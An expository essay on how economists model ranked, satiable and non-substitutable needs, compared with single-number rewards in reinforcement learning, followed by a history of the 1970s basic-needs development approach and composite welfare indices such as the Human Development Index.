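# Ranked and satiable needs versus scalar reward functions

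## What do economists mean by needs, and engineers by a scalar reward?

A need, in economics and philosophy, is something a person must have to avoid serious harm, such as water, food or shelter. Many economists have held that needs differ from ordinary tastes: a need can be fully met, plenty of one necessity does not make up for the lack of another, and some needs come before others. Standard economic theory instead gives every option a single number, its utility, and a person prefers the option with the higher number. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error, and engineers train it to collect as much as possible of a single number, the reward. How well one number can express the economists' picture of needs depends on the feature in question, and the features are easy to confuse.

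A household of two people has 60 dollars a week to spend on water, food and entertainment. Water costs 10 cents a litre, a meal costs 1 dollar and an hour of films costs 2 dollars. To stay healthy, the two of them need 100 litres of water and 40 meals a week, which cost 50 dollars and leave 10 for five hours of films. They could buy a sixth hour by going without 20 litres of water. Most people would advise against it, but their reasons might differ. They might think that an hour of films is worth less than 20 litres of water, that no quantity of films makes up for thirst, or that water comes before everything else. These are different rules, and they lead to different advice once prices or amounts change.

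### Needs and wants

Gough (2014), in *Climate Change and Sustainable Welfare*, builds on a theory of need that he developed with Len Doyal. People need whatever they must have to avoid serious harm, which Gough defines as a significant impairment in pursuing the goals they value, whatever those are. Feeling anxious or unhappy is not enough to count as serious harm. Wants come from a person's own preferences and cultural surroundings. Whether the household needs water depends on facts about human physiology and water, while whether it wants films depends on the attitudes of the two people in it. People can need something without knowing that it exists, as a diabetic can need insulin, but they cannot want it without knowing about it.

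Philosophers disagree about how important the distinction is. Brian Barry held that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to do Y", so all that matters is the end, Y. David Wiggins replied that some needs are categorical, because the purpose of avoiding harm is already part of what the word means. The encyclopedia article *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* covers this dispute and adds a more practical doubt. People once thought of refrigeration and Internet access as things some of them would like, and now widely think of them as needs, which raises the suspicion that a need is only a desire that society has come to expect will be satisfied. *To Have a Need* (Colton 2023) rejects Wiggins's detailed account as inadequate and analyses need in terms of how the quality of a person's life depends on having the thing. The household example avoids most of these difficulties,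 since water and food are needs on any of these views and a sixth hour of films is hard to defend as one.

Standard welfare economics does not distinguish needs from other preferences. Gough quotes the philosopher Henry Shue's complaint that an epicure's wish for more seasoning and a starving child's wish for water both count as preferences, differing only in how much each person would pay. In *Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, 1906–1994*, their memoir of an economist who spent decades criticising consumer theory, Maneschi and Zamagni trace this to the late nineteenth century. Economists had earlier seen consumption as serving a whole range of needs, but they came to treat it as an activity with one output, utility. The differences between water and films then mattered only as differences in how much utility each produced.

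### Satiable, non-substitutable, ranked

A need is satiable if a person can meet it in full, after which more of the same good does nothing further to satisfy it. The level at which the need counts as met is its threshold, here 100 litres and 40 meals. Gough argues that extra nutrition, for example, improves health less and less until it has no further benefit. He concedes that health care fits this pattern badly, because very large sums can keep buying small improvements, so we need to check whether each need is satiable.

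Needs are non-substitutable if a surplus in one does not make up for a shortfall in another. Gough's example is that more education does nothing for someone who is starving. In the standard theory of preference, the default assumption is instead that if a person loses a little of one good, some extra amount of another will leave them exactly as well off as before. The test for substitutability also applies to a need and a want, such as water and films.

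One criterion has strict priority over another when no gain on the second, however large, outweighs any loss on the first, however small. If water has strict priority over films, the household will not give up a single litre of water for any number of hours of films.

Descriptions of need often combine these properties, but each can hold without the other two. For example, if the household has no use for a 101st litre of water but would accept one extra hour of films as fair compensation for 15 missing litres, its need for water is satiable, but films can make up for missing water, and water does not take priority over films.

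A different household lives on dried food that takes 2.5 litres of water a portion to cook, feeds any neighbour who turns up, and judges the week by the number of meals it serves. Neither water nor food is any use to it without the other, so the two are non-substitutable. But there is no amount of either beyond which more never helps, because more of both always means more meals. Neither need ranks above the other. With 50 litres and 40 portions, the household can serve only 20 meals, so it would give up ten portions for another 25 litres, which would let it serve 30. With plenty of water and little food, it would trade water for food.

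Strict priority can also hold without non-substitutability or satiability. Suppose the household ranks water above food and always wants more water, however much it has. No quantity of food then makes up for a lost litre of water, but an extra litre makes up for any number of missing meals. This violates non-substitutability, which rules out compensating for hunger with surplus water. The need for water is not satiable either, since the household never has enough.

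Some economists treat satiation and the ranking of needs as separate properties. In *Post-Keynesian Consumer Choice Theory for the Economics of Sustainable Forest Management*, Lavoie lists them as the principles of satiation and subordination. He concludes from subordination in particular that utility must be a vector (a list of numbers) rather than a scalar (one number).

### Three bundles, two rankings

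A utility function assigns each option a real number, so that a preferred option always has the higher number. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025), u(p) ≥ u(q) exactly when p is at least as good as q. For a short list of options, such a function is easy to write down by numbering the options from worst to best.

A lexicographic ordering ranks options by the first criterion and uses the next only to break ties. Dictionaries order words this way, using the second letter only for words that share the first. Formally, a list u = (u₁, u₂, …) ranks above a list v if uₖ > vₖ at the first position k where they differ. In this example, the household's criteria are water, then meals, then films, and it compares three bundles that each cost 60 dollars.

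| Bundle | Water (litres) | Meals | Films (hours) | Lexicographic rank | Thresholded rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300 | 30 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 100 | 40 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 80 | 40 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The plain lexicographic ranking is A, B, C, because the amounts of water are 300, 100 and 80. There are no ties, so the other columns don't affect the order. The household prefers A although A leaves it ten meals short. Given a free choice, it would do even worse, spending all 60 dollars on 600 litres of water. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 serve as utilities for these three bundles, but when amounts can vary continuously, no utility function reproduces a lexicographic ordering, as Shakerinava and colleagues note.

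People who say that water comes first almost always mean that a household should secure enough water before food, not that extra water always matters more than food. A thresholded lexicographic ordering comes closer to this meaning than a plain lexicographic ordering, because it treats all amounts of a higher criterion above its threshold as ties. Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, define it by replacing each amount x with min(x, τ), where τ is the threshold for that criterion, and then comparing the results lexicographically. The last criterion has no threshold, so its amounts are left unchanged.

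With thresholds of 100 litres and 40 meals, A becomes (100, 30, 0), B stays at (100, 40, 5) and C stays at (80, 40, 6). A and B now tie on water, so B ranks above A because it has more meals. C comes last because it has less water than either, and its hours of films are not compared. The new order is B, A, C.

For water and food, this ordering has all three properties. Unlike in the plain ordering, surplus water does not make up for hunger, and water keeps strict priority below its threshold. But a household that followed the rule exactly would choose 100 litres and no meals over 99 litres and 40 meals, since the hundredth litre has the same priority as the first. Someone who finds this absurd can still accept that water is satiable and that food cannot replace it, and reject only the strict priority.

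### The household's week as a learning problem

Engineers usually model repeated choice as a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the standard account. For the household, each day is one step. The state each morning consists of the day of the week, the money left, the water in the tank, the food in the cupboard, and the litres, meals and hours of films consumed so far. The action is what the household buys and uses that day. For the next state to depend only on the present state and action, the engineer's description of the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. If yesterday's thirst affects today's health, for example, today's state must include a record of that thirst.

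A policy is a rule that says which action to take, or with what probabilities, in each state. "Buy water whenever the tank holds less than 15 litres, and otherwise buy food" is part of one. After each action the household receives a scalar reward, a single number, and the return is the sum of these rewards over time. Engineers often discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, which gives

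G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward on Wednesday counts 0.81 times as much as the same reward on Monday. The household's task is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over the possible outcomes of chance events, such as a broken pipe.

The engineer still has to choose the rewards. One option is to give a single reward on Sunday night that scores the whole week. Another is to give a reward every evening. The return then adds up the evening rewards, so an enjoyable Saturday can make up for a Tuesday without water.

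The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that every goal or purpose amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number received over time. Ranked and satiable needs test this claim. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) finds that it holds only if goals meet certain conditions.

### A rate of exchange for thirst

To write a household's goal as a number rather than a ranking, an engineer has to combine its several objectives, most commonly in a weighted sum. Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton list "weighted combinations of objectives" among the goals that a scalar reward can represent, in a passage that *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) quotes and disputes. Tercan and Prabhu point out that the designer must supply the weights. That is reasonable when every objective is already an amount of money, but much harder when the objectives are money, time and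 carbon emissions. A reward function also cannot encode every goal; according to *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024), any two outcomes must be comparable and any two values must have a common measure.

Every set of weights implies rates of exchange, even if the designer didn't think of them that way. In an example from *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a robot that collects empty cans receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 whenever its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Four cans therefore outweigh one rescue. That is acceptable for an office robot, but the same arithmetic would let enough of some other good outweigh running out of drinking water.

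Suppose an engineer scores the household's week at 1 point for each litre of water up to 100, 10 points for each meal up to 40, and 15 points for each hour of films. The caps account for satiability, since the extra 200 litres in bundle A earn nothing. The weights also imply that one hour of films makes up for 15 litres of missing water. At the original prices, the highest-scoring week is still bundle B, which the thresholded ordering also ranks first. Two dollars buys either an hour of films, for 15 points, or 20 litres of water, for 20 points, and food earns as many points per dollar as water, so the household fills both needs before it spends anything on films.

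Then the price of films falls to 1 dollar an hour. A dollar spent on films now earns 15 points, against 10 for water or food, so the highest-scoring week is 60 hours of films with no water and no meals. The result is so extreme because the sixtieth hour adds as many points as the first. An engineer could make later hours count for less, or raise the weight on water so that the household gives it up only if films become even cheaper. Under the thresholded ordering, the household would buy 100 litres of water, 40 meals and ten hours of films instead of five.

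## How have economists modelled wants as ranked and satiable?

In 1871 the Austrian economist Carl Menger explained the value of goods by the needs they serve. *Utility* (Georgescu-Roegen, 1968) retells his story of an isolated farmer. After a miserable harvest, the farmer uses all the grain to keep the family alive. A larger harvest also provides seed for the next season, then fodder for the animals, then mash for drinks, and eventually food for a pet parrot. If mice then eat one sack, only the parrot goes without. Each sack is therefore worth only as much as the least important want the harvest satisfies, even though any sack could have fed the family.

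"Want" has a wider meaning here than in Gough's theory. Menger and his follower Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk used a German word that translators render as "want" or "need", and applied it to both the family's hunger and the parrot's food. Böhm-Bawerk supposed that sensible people have a scale of wants more or less clearly in mind, which differs between people and changes over time. McCulloch (1977) points out in *The Austrian Theory of the Marginal Use and of Ordinal Marginal Utility* that Böhm-Bawerk ranked concrete wants, such as one portion of food for one purpose, rather than whole categories such as food.

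In a table of Menger's that Georgescu-Roegen reproduces, successive portions of the most important need are rated 10, 9, 6, 5, 3 and 1, and successive portions of the next need are rated 8, 4, 2 and 1. Both needs are satiable, because each list ends. Someone choosing between them would take two portions of the first, one of the second, two more of the first, and so on. The person turns to the second need long before meeting the first in full, so the first does not have strict priority as a whole. A household might likewise put drinking water before any food, but the first few meals before water for washing.

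### Four wants, sixteen combinations

A ranking of single wants does not determine how people will use two units of a good, because they then choose between pairs of wants. McCulloch states two assumptions that the Austrians left implicit. The first is that people rank every set of wants, including the empty set. The second is that this ranking is additive, meaning that people can compare two sets by ignoring the wants they share. For example, if people prefer b to c, they also prefer a and b together to a and c together.

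In McCulloch's example, one unit of a good can satisfy any one of four wants, a, b, c and d, in decreasing order of importance. There are 2⁴ = 16 sets, and a hypothetical person ranks them as follows, from best to worst:

abcd, abc, abd, acd, ab, bcd, ac, ad, bc, bd, a, cd, b, c, d, none.

McCulloch numbers the sets of wants from 15 for abcd down to 0 for none. A person with one unit can satisfy only one want, and chooses a. With two units, the best available set is ab, at rank 11. The marginal use of a unit is whatever the person would give up without it. Without the second unit, the person would go back from ab to a, so the marginal use of that unit is b.

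| Units | Wants satisfied | Rank of that set | Marginal use of the last unit | Rank of the marginal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 5 | a | 5 |
| 2 | ab | 11 | b | 3 |
| 3 | abc | 14 | c | 2 |
| 4 | abcd | 15 | d | 1 |
| 5 | abcd | 15 | none | 0 |

The last column is McCulloch's version of marginal utility, and it falls with every unit until the fifth adds nothing. The ranks express only an order, so subtracting one from another would be a mistake. The differences between the ranks in the third column are 5, 6, 3 and 1, which would make the second unit worth more than the first. Squaring all the ranks would change these differences, but the marginal uses would keep their order, at 25, 9, 4, 1 and 0. Marginal utility can therefore diminish even if nobody can measure satisfaction.

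Although a is the most important want, the set bc has rank 7 and a alone has rank 5. This person would give up a for b and c, or for b and d, but not for c and d. Strict priority would require a to outrank the other three wants combined, which gives a different order:

abcd, abc, abd, ab, acd, ac, ad, a, bcd, bc, bd, b, cd, c, d, none.

Both orders are additive and put a before b, b before c, and c before d. Someone with one, two, three or four units would use them the same way under either order. The choices differ only if some wants take more of the good than others. If a takes two units while b and c take one each, a person with two units would satisfy b and c under McCulloch's order, and a under strict priority.

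People who say which of their wants matters most have not said whether several lesser wants together could outweigh it. McCulloch's order can even be reproduced by adding up points. If a, b, c and d score 11, 8, 6 and 4, ranking all sixteen sets by their totals gives the same order as his.

### Georgescu-Roegen's wants without a common measure

Menger's farmer has only one good. With several goods, the want that an extra unit of grain serves depends on how much milk, wood and other goods the farmer has. Georgescu-Roegen argues that Menger's theory could not explain prices in this case, and that repairing it would have required a ranking of all sets of wants, which McCulloch later used. Menger's followers instead treated importance as a measurable quantity of satisfaction, and so, in Georgescu-Roegen's view, gave up his most distinctive idea while keeping his vocabulary.

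Georgescu-Roegen (1954), in *Choice, Expectations and Measurability*, returned to wants as distinct from utility and analysed their structure. His later encyclopedia article restates the main principles. The subordination of wants means that people must satisfy a more basic want before they feel the next one, which implies that each want is satiable. The growth of wants means that there is always a next one. The irreducibility of wants means that satisfying one does not substitute for satisfying another, so no amount of food will save someone dying of thirst.

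He divides wants broadly into necessities, conveniences and luxuries. Everyone shares the necessities, which he ranks as water, food, rest and shelter. Members of the same culture rank conveniences in the same way, but luxuries are personal, so one person prefers a film camera to a fishing rod and another prefers the rod. He admits that the boundaries between wants are blurred and that his account is simplified.

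Irreducibility is what the previous section called non-substitutability, and subordination is close to strict priority. The example of thirst supports only irreducibility. Food does not relieve thirst and water does not relieve hunger, so the example gives no reason to rank water above food. The ranking has to come from subordination, which is a much stronger claim. A person who is slightly thirsty can still have a strong desire for food.

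In Georgescu-Roegen's example, a person wants food, taste and company, in that order, and has only two goods, margarine and butter. The person prefers the taste of butter, and 2,000 calories a day are enough food. Below 2,000 calories, the person always prefers the bundle with more calories, and chooses the one with more butter only if the calories are equal. The person therefore prefers 1,500 calories of margarine to 1,400 of butter, but prefers 1,000 of margarine with 500 of butter to either. Once both bundles contain at least 2,000 calories, the person chooses the one with more butter. If they contain equal amounts of butter, the person chooses the one with more margarine, which can feed more guests.

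If x₁ is margarine and x₂ is butter, both in calories, this amounts to comparing the lists

(min(x₁ + x₂, 2000), x₂, x₁)

lexicographically. The wants are strictly ranked, but the goods are not. A hungry person can replace a calorie of butter with slightly more than a calorie of margarine and be better off, because both goods serve the want for food.

No two different bundles tie under this rule, whereas standard consumer theory assumes that ties exist. If a person prefers bundle A to bundle M, and M to bundle B, the theory assumes that some bundle on the line between A and B is exactly as good as M. Georgescu-Roegen calls this the indifference postulate. His example violates the postulate but satisfies the other usual axioms of choice, so he concludes that a theory of choice does not need it. He also concludes that no single index can represent the ordering, which agrees with Debreu's work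 on the conditions for a utility function.

### When enough of one thing outweighs another

The indifference postulate rests on an assumption that economists call Archimedean, after the principle that enough copies of a short length will exceed any longer one. Drakopoulos (2005), in *The Paradox of Happiness*, states it for two goods. If a person prefers (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂), some larger amount x of the first good reverses the preference, so that (x, y₂) is better than (x₁, y₁). In his example, enough perfume could make up for any loss of food.

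According to Stahn's *Ordre lexicographique, besoins et préférences dans l'œuvre de Georgescu-Roegen* (2006), Georgescu-Roegen systematically rejected this assumption using lexicographic orderings, but did not carry the argument through. Stahn tries to strengthen the argument with lattice theory, a branch of mathematics that studies orderings.

Rejecting the Archimedean assumption in Drakopoulos's form does not require accepting strict priority. Under the points system in the previous section, once the household has 100 litres of water, no extra water makes up for ten missing meals, so satiability is enough to violate the assumption for water. But water and food do not have strict priority over films, because films can make up for missing water or food.

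### Vectors and thresholds

Chipman (1960) later gave rankings of this kind a general form. In *The Foundations of Utility*, he showed that lists of real numbers, compared lexicographically, can represent any transitive ordering of any set of alternatives. If the ordering also satisfies a condition he calls the Axiom of Substitution, each list needs only one number. In this framework, ordinary utility is a special case of vector utility.

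This generality also limits the result's usefulness for the theory of ranked needs. Mandler has since shown that any preference can be written as a lexicographic ordering of yes-or-no criteria, such as "at least 100 litres of water". Given enough criteria, this form fits even a consumer who is willing to trade any good for any other. Calling a household's preferences lexicographic is therefore informative only if we also specify the criteria. A short list that begins with water and food is a much stronger hypothesis than a long list of arbitrary tests.

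In *The Lexicographic Consumer Theory*, the Philippine economist José Encarnación (1981) worked out what such preferences imply for shopping. He treats the consumer's choice as a nonlinear programming problem, a search for the best value of one quantity within limits set by others. Under certain conditions he obtains counterparts of familiar results, including the Slutsky equation, which separates the effect of a price change on what a consumer buys into the part due to the change in relative prices and the part due to being able to afford more or less overall.

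Drakopoulos's model is easier to apply. Each need except the last has a threshold, which he marks with a star. The table shows his cases for the household, with a water threshold of 100 litres.

| Case | Example | Preferred bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Both bundles fall short of water, by different amounts | 90 litres and no meals, or 80 litres and 40 meals | 90 litres and no meals |
| Both fall short of water by the same amount | 80 litres and 30 meals, or 80 litres and 20 meals | 80 litres and 30 meals |
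| Only one contains enough water | 110 litres and no meals, or 90 litres and 40 meals | 110 litres and no meals |
| Both contain enough water | 110 litres and 30 meals, or 300 litres and 20 meals | 110 litres and 30 meals |

When both bundles contain enough water, the household applies the same rules to meals, and it compares films only when both bundles also contain enough food. Drakopoulos denies that this is lexicographic choice, because a lexicographic ordering allows virtually no substitution, while his model allows a good deal once the household reaches the threshold. In the last row, the household does give up 190 litres of surplus water for ten meals, which a plain lexicographic ordering would forbid. Below the threshold, however, his rules allow no more substitution than a lexicographic ordering does, and taken together they are very nearly the thresholded lexicographic ordering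 of the previous section.

Drakopoulos then applies the idea to income y and other sources of satisfaction z, such as friendship or freedom, to explain why higher incomes seem to add little to happiness in rich countries. Life satisfaction follows one function, U₁(y, z), below a target income y*, and another, U₂(y, z), above it. Extra income raises both, but raises U₁ faster. This model is weaker than the four cases. If U₁ = 3y + z, for instance, the conditions on the slopes still hold, but three extra units of z make up for one missing unit of income even below the target. Income also keeps adding to satisfaction above the target, whereas in the four cases it no longer counts. His graph of satisfaction against income, steep at first and flatter after y*, therefore fits an ordinary utility function as well as it fits a ranking of needs.

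### Minimum quantities in ordinary utility

Mainstream theory assumes the opposite, which Drakopoulos and Karayiannis (2004) call unlimited substitutability in *The Historical Development of Hierarchical Behavior in Economic Thought*. Textbooks usually also assume non-satiation, which in its strong form means that having more of any good, and no less of the others, is always better.

Older economists did not assume that people always want more of every good. Drakopoulos and Karayiannis (2007), in *The Paradox of Happiness*, a study of eighteenth- and nineteenth-century writers, cite Adam Smith's remark that the size of the stomach limits everyone's desire for food, while the desire for fine buildings, clothes and furniture seems to have no limit. Smith's view is compatible with a weaker form of non-satiation, which requires only that some small change could always make a person better off.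 The household with enough water and food meets this condition because it would always welcome another hour of films.

Economists can also include minimum needs in a utility function without ranking them. The best-known way is the Stone-Geary function, named after Richard Stone and Roy Geary:

U = β₁ ln(x₁ − γ₁) + β₂ ln(x₂ − γ₂) + … + βₙ ln(xₙ − γₙ)

Here xᵢ is the amount of good i and γᵢ is its subsistence quantity. The weights βᵢ are positive and add up to 1. The formula applies only when every xᵢ is greater than γᵢ, since the logarithm of zero or a negative number has no real value. A consumer with budget m who faces prices pᵢ gets the most utility by spending

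pᵢxᵢ = pᵢγᵢ + βᵢ(m − p₁γ₁ − … − pₙγₙ)

on each good. In other words, the consumer first pays for all the subsistence quantities and then divides the rest of the budget in fixed shares.

Suppose the household's subsistence quantities are 100 litres of water, 40 meals and no films, and the weights are 0.2 for water, 0.3 for meals and 0.5 for films. At the original prices, these quantities cost 50 of its 60 dollars. The household divides the other 10 dollars according to the weights, spending 2 on water, 3 on meals and 5 on films, so in total it buys 120 litres, 43 meals and two and a half hours of films.

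Above the minimums, the household will give up some of one good in exchange for enough of another. If its water falls from 120 to 101 litres, 5.8 extra hours of films keep its utility the same. If its water falls to 100.1 litres, it needs 18.3 extra hours. The compensation needed grows without limit as the amount of water approaches 100 litres, but it is finite for any amount above that. No quantity of films would make the household accept 100 litres or less.

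The Stone-Geary function thus protects a minimum, but it does not make the need satiable. The household buys 20 litres more than it needs to subsist, and would buy still more if it were richer. The function also does not rank water and food. A household with 40 dollars cannot afford both minimums, so the function is undefined for all of its options and cannot be used to decide whether to go short of water or food. A ranking of needs would be most useful in this situation.

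### Why most economists assume substitution

*Probabilising the consumer* (Lenfant, 2018) recounts that by 1950 the theory of the consumer could look like the most accomplished part of economics. Its defenders had good reasons to keep substitution at its centre. People respond to prices, buying less beef and more chicken when beef becomes expensive. The simplest explanation is that they were close to indifferent between the last portion of beef and a little more chicken. Under a plain lexicographic ordering with water ranked first, a household would spend everything on water, which no one does.

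Economists who rank wants reply that people can substitute goods without substituting wants. In Georgescu-Roegen's example, margarine costs 10 cents per 100 calories, butter costs 20 cents, and a person has 3 dollars a day. The person needs 2,000 calories, which margarine alone would provide for 2 dollars. The remaining dollar goes to replacing margarine with butter, at an extra 10 cents per 100 calories, so the person buys 1,000 calories of each. If the price of butter falls to 15 cents, the same dollar replaces all the margarine. Demand for butter doubles when its price falls by a quarter, even though the person puts getting enough food strictly before taste at both prices.

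The same person buys *more* margarine if its price rises. At 12 cents per 100 calories, 2,000 calories of margarine cost 2.40 dollars, which leaves 60 cents. That is only enough to replace 750 of those calories with butter, so the person buys 1,250 calories of margarine instead of 1,000. Standard theory also allows for such cases, but as exceptions.

Observed responses to prices therefore neither refute nor support ranked wants. The Stone-Geary household also reacts only mildly when a necessity becomes more expensive. If the price of water rises by half, it cuts its purchases from 120 litres to about 107. To tell the two theories apart, economists would need to know which wants each purchase serves, but market data cover only the purchases.

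Another argument concerns general equilibrium, a state in which one set of prices balances supply and demand in all markets at once. Deutsch, in *Hierarchy of Needs and the Measurement of Poverty and Standards of Living*, reports an objection, emphasised by Gérard Debreu in 1959, that lexicographic orderings produce discontinuities and other irregularities that tend to prevent such an equilibrium from existing.

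The thresholded household shows that a jump in the ranking need not cause a jump in demand. It can rank its hundredth litre of water above a week's food, but with 9 dollars it buys 90 litres, with 10 dollars it buys 100, and with 11 dollars it buys 100 and one meal. As long as it can buy water by the litre at a steady price, its purchases change smoothly with its budget. Anyone raising the objection must therefore show that it holds in particular markets. The example does not prove that an equilibrium exists in general, and Encarnación's counterparts of the standard results also hold only under certain conditions.

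In *Consumer Choice of Qualities*, Encarnación (1986) also derives from lexicographic preferences the common observation that people buy better-quality goods as their incomes rise, which he says standard theory does not explain. The person in the butter example does this at the original prices, living on margarine with 2 dollars a day and on butter with 4. The Italian economist Luigi Pasinetti, whom Deutsch quotes, similarly held that an order of priority among people's wants becomes visible as their incomes grow, though he accepted that they substitute among goods at any given income.

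The objection that the hierarchical school finds hardest to answer comes from the Austrians' own theory. If people rank single portions of each need rather than whole categories, portions of different needs alternate in the ranking, as they do in Menger's table. The smaller the portions, the more the ranking resembles a gradual trade-off between goods. In all of McCulloch's examples, ranked sets of wants lead to the kind of preferences over goods that standard theory assumes, where people tend to favour mixed bundles over extreme ones.

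Some economists treated indifference as a logical necessity, arguing that a person could not move from disliking an exchange to liking it without passing through indifference. Georgescu-Roegen replied that, by the same reasoning, there would have to be another state between indifference and preference, and so on without end. He thought that no experiment on behaviour could confirm or refute the postulate. His reply shows that indifference is an assumption, though it may still be a good one. Dividing wants finely weakens the case for giving all water priority over all food, but it does not affect irreducibility, because food does not relieve thirst however small the portions are.

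Georgescu-Roegen also thought that economists lost something useful by merging all wants into utility. Many of them held that nobody can compare one person's utility with another's. But he argued that if everyone shares the same necessities, it makes objective sense to tax people who spend their summers at luxurious resorts in order to feed the starving. He saw no such justification for taxing motorboat owners to buy hunting equipment for others, because people have no common ranking of luxuries. Similarly, he argued that planners can estimate fairly easily what people will need where most incomes barely cover basic wants, but that this becomes difficult once many people can afford luxuries.

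## What did the basic-needs approach ask planners to do?

In the 1970s, development planners set out to work out what people in poor countries needed and to supply it, a task Georgescu-Roegen thought feasible there. In June 1976 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for employment, held its World Employment Conference in Geneva. Delegates from governments, employers and trade unions proposed that countries make meeting basic needs the overriding aim of development. Their declaration and programme of action appear in the ILO's *Employment, growth and basic needs* (1978).

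Until then, planners had judged success mainly by the growth of gross national product (GNP), the total value of what a country produces. By that measure they were succeeding. *First Things First* (Streeten, Burki and colleagues, 1981) reports that income per head in developing countries other than China grew by 3 percent a year between 1950 and 1975. But the World Bank estimated that about 750 million people still lived below a poverty line based on nutrition. Before the conference, Emmerij counted 300 million people in the same countries who had too little work or none (*Employment, Basic Needs and the International Division of Labour*).

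A briefing paper by the British research institute ODI quotes the conference's definition of basic needs. Under this definition, a family needs a minimum of private consumption, including adequate food, shelter and clothing, and some household equipment, as well as essential services such as safe drinking water, sanitation, health care and education. The programme asked governments to make employment and basic needs "a priority objective". This is much weaker than strict priority, since a government can have several priority objectives and give up a little of one for a lot of another.

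### Specified goods instead of average income

Between 1978 and 1980 a group at the World Bank, including Paul Streeten, Norman Hicks and Frances Stewart, tried to turn this aim into instructions for planners. The planner chooses goods and services, such as calories or clean water, and sets a target level for each. The planner then finds out which groups fall short, such as children under five or villagers in remote regions, and tries to bring them up to the target within about a generation. In the simplest version, called "count, cost, and deliver", the planner counts the people who lack something, works out what it would cost to supply them, and supplies them.

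Streeten and colleagues give several reasons for not relying on higher incomes alone. A household with more money still can't get clean water if nobody supplies it in the district. Some families spend extra income on polished rice, which is less nutritious than the coarse grain they ate before. Men often get a larger share of the household's food than women and children, and people who are too old or ill to work may earn nothing however fast the economy grows. Raising incomes can also be slow. In one simulation, a government invested 2 percent of GNP in capital for the poor every year for 25 years. After 40 years, this had raised the consumption of the poorest 40 percent by only 23 percent. Sri Lanka, by contrast, had reached a life expectancy of 69 years with an income of 200 dollars per person.

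The approach assumes that more of the money goes to meeting basic needs when planners target those needs directly. It also rests on the value judgement that planners should attach "substantially less importance" to anything else that extra resources could do. Planners could follow this by giving other uses a low weight, without giving basic needs strict priority.

Meeting one need before another does not give it strict priority either. Since a country cannot meet all needs at once, Streeten and colleagues arrange the hierarchy as "a succession in time". A government that plans to dig wells this year and build schools next year could still delay the wells briefly if that let it build many more schools.

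Critics argued that spending on basic needs would slow growth and so leave later generations poorer. Streeten and colleagues responded by comparing nine economies. Brazil grew quickly but improved less than average on measures of basic needs, while South Korea and Taiwan did well on both. Streeten added these two to the World Bank's original seven as examples of doing both, so the comparison shows that a country can meet needs and grow quickly, but not how much a particular programme would slow growth.

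In *Basic Needs in the Year 2000*, Streeten (1980) argued that planners could meet the basic needs of the world's poor by 2000, sooner and with fewer resources than by relying on rising incomes alone. But many people in developing countries suspected that rich countries were offering them wells as a substitute for industry and fairer trade. After Mexico announced in 1982 that it could not pay its foreign debts, the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank lent to indebted countries on condition that they cut public spending and opened their markets. These policies, called structural adjustment, dominated the 1980s.

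In 1990 the United Nations Development Programme published its first *Human Development Report*, directed by Mahbub ul Haq, who had started the World Bank's work on basic needs. The report defined the aim of development as widening what people are able to do and be. Streeten (1995), in *Human Development*, admits that such changes can look like a series of fads but regards them as an evolution in thinking.

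### Can planners weight needs into one index?

Planners who aim at several needs have to measure progress on each, and many would like to add the results up. GNP adds up very different goods by using market prices as weights, but literacy and infant survival have no market prices. Hicks and Streeten (1979) reviewed the alternatives in *Indicators of development* and concluded that separate social indicators were the most promising supplement to GNP. An edited version of their paper became a chapter of *First Things First*.

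GNP was a poor guide to needs. In data for 1970, differences in GNP per head accounted for about half of the variation between countries in seven social indicators, including literacy and infant mortality. Among developing countries, they accounted for only a quarter. One reason is that these indicators have upper limits. Life expectancy reached 70 years in countries with about $2,000 per head and was no higher in countries with $5,000.

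The best-known composite at the time was Morris's Physical Quality of Life Index, the plain average of scores for literacy, infant mortality and life expectancy at age one. Each score ran from 0 for the worst country to 100 for the best. Hicks and Streeten objected that nobody could defend the equal weights, and that the choice of scale also affects the result. In their example, a life expectancy of 60 years scores 57 on a scale from 40 to 75 years, but only 33 on a scale from 40 to 100. The choice of scale can even reverse a ranking, as the table shows for two invented countries and an index that averages life expectancy and literacy.

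| Country | Life expectancy (years) | Literacy (percent) | Index, scale 40 to 75 | Index, scale 40 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 50 | 54 | 42 |
| Y | 50 | 75 | 52 | 46 |

One year of life is worth as much as 2.9 percentage points of literacy on the shorter scale, which puts X first, but only 1.7 points on the longer scale, which puts Y first.

Some researchers replied that changing the weights hardly affected their rankings, because countries that did well on one indicator usually did well on the others. Hicks and Streeten used this to argue against having an index, since any one indicator is enough when they all move together, and an average hides the differences planners most need to know about when they don't. Where a single number was unavoidable, they suggested life expectancy at birth, because food, clean water and sanitation all affect it. They conceded that people can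 live long and still be miserable.

They also noted that a composite index would make no sense if needs were strictly non-substitutable, though Streeten did not hold that they were. Non-substitutability would rule out a weighted average, but a single number can still reflect part of it. For example, an index that uses only a country's lowest score does not rise when the country improves on anything else.

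Haq nevertheless wanted a single number simple enough to compete with GNP, and the 1990 report introduced the Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. At first the index was the average of three scores between 0 and 1. Since 2010 the United Nations has multiplied the three scores and taken the cube root, which penalises uneven results. A country with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 has an average of 0.70 but an index of only 0.62, so it now ranks below a country with 0.65 on all three. Gains in one need can still offset losses in another. If the lowest score falls from 0.3 to 0.25, raising the other two from 0.9 to 0.99 keeps the index from falling. The 2025 report ranks Iceland highest, at 0.972, and South Sudan lowest, at 0.388.

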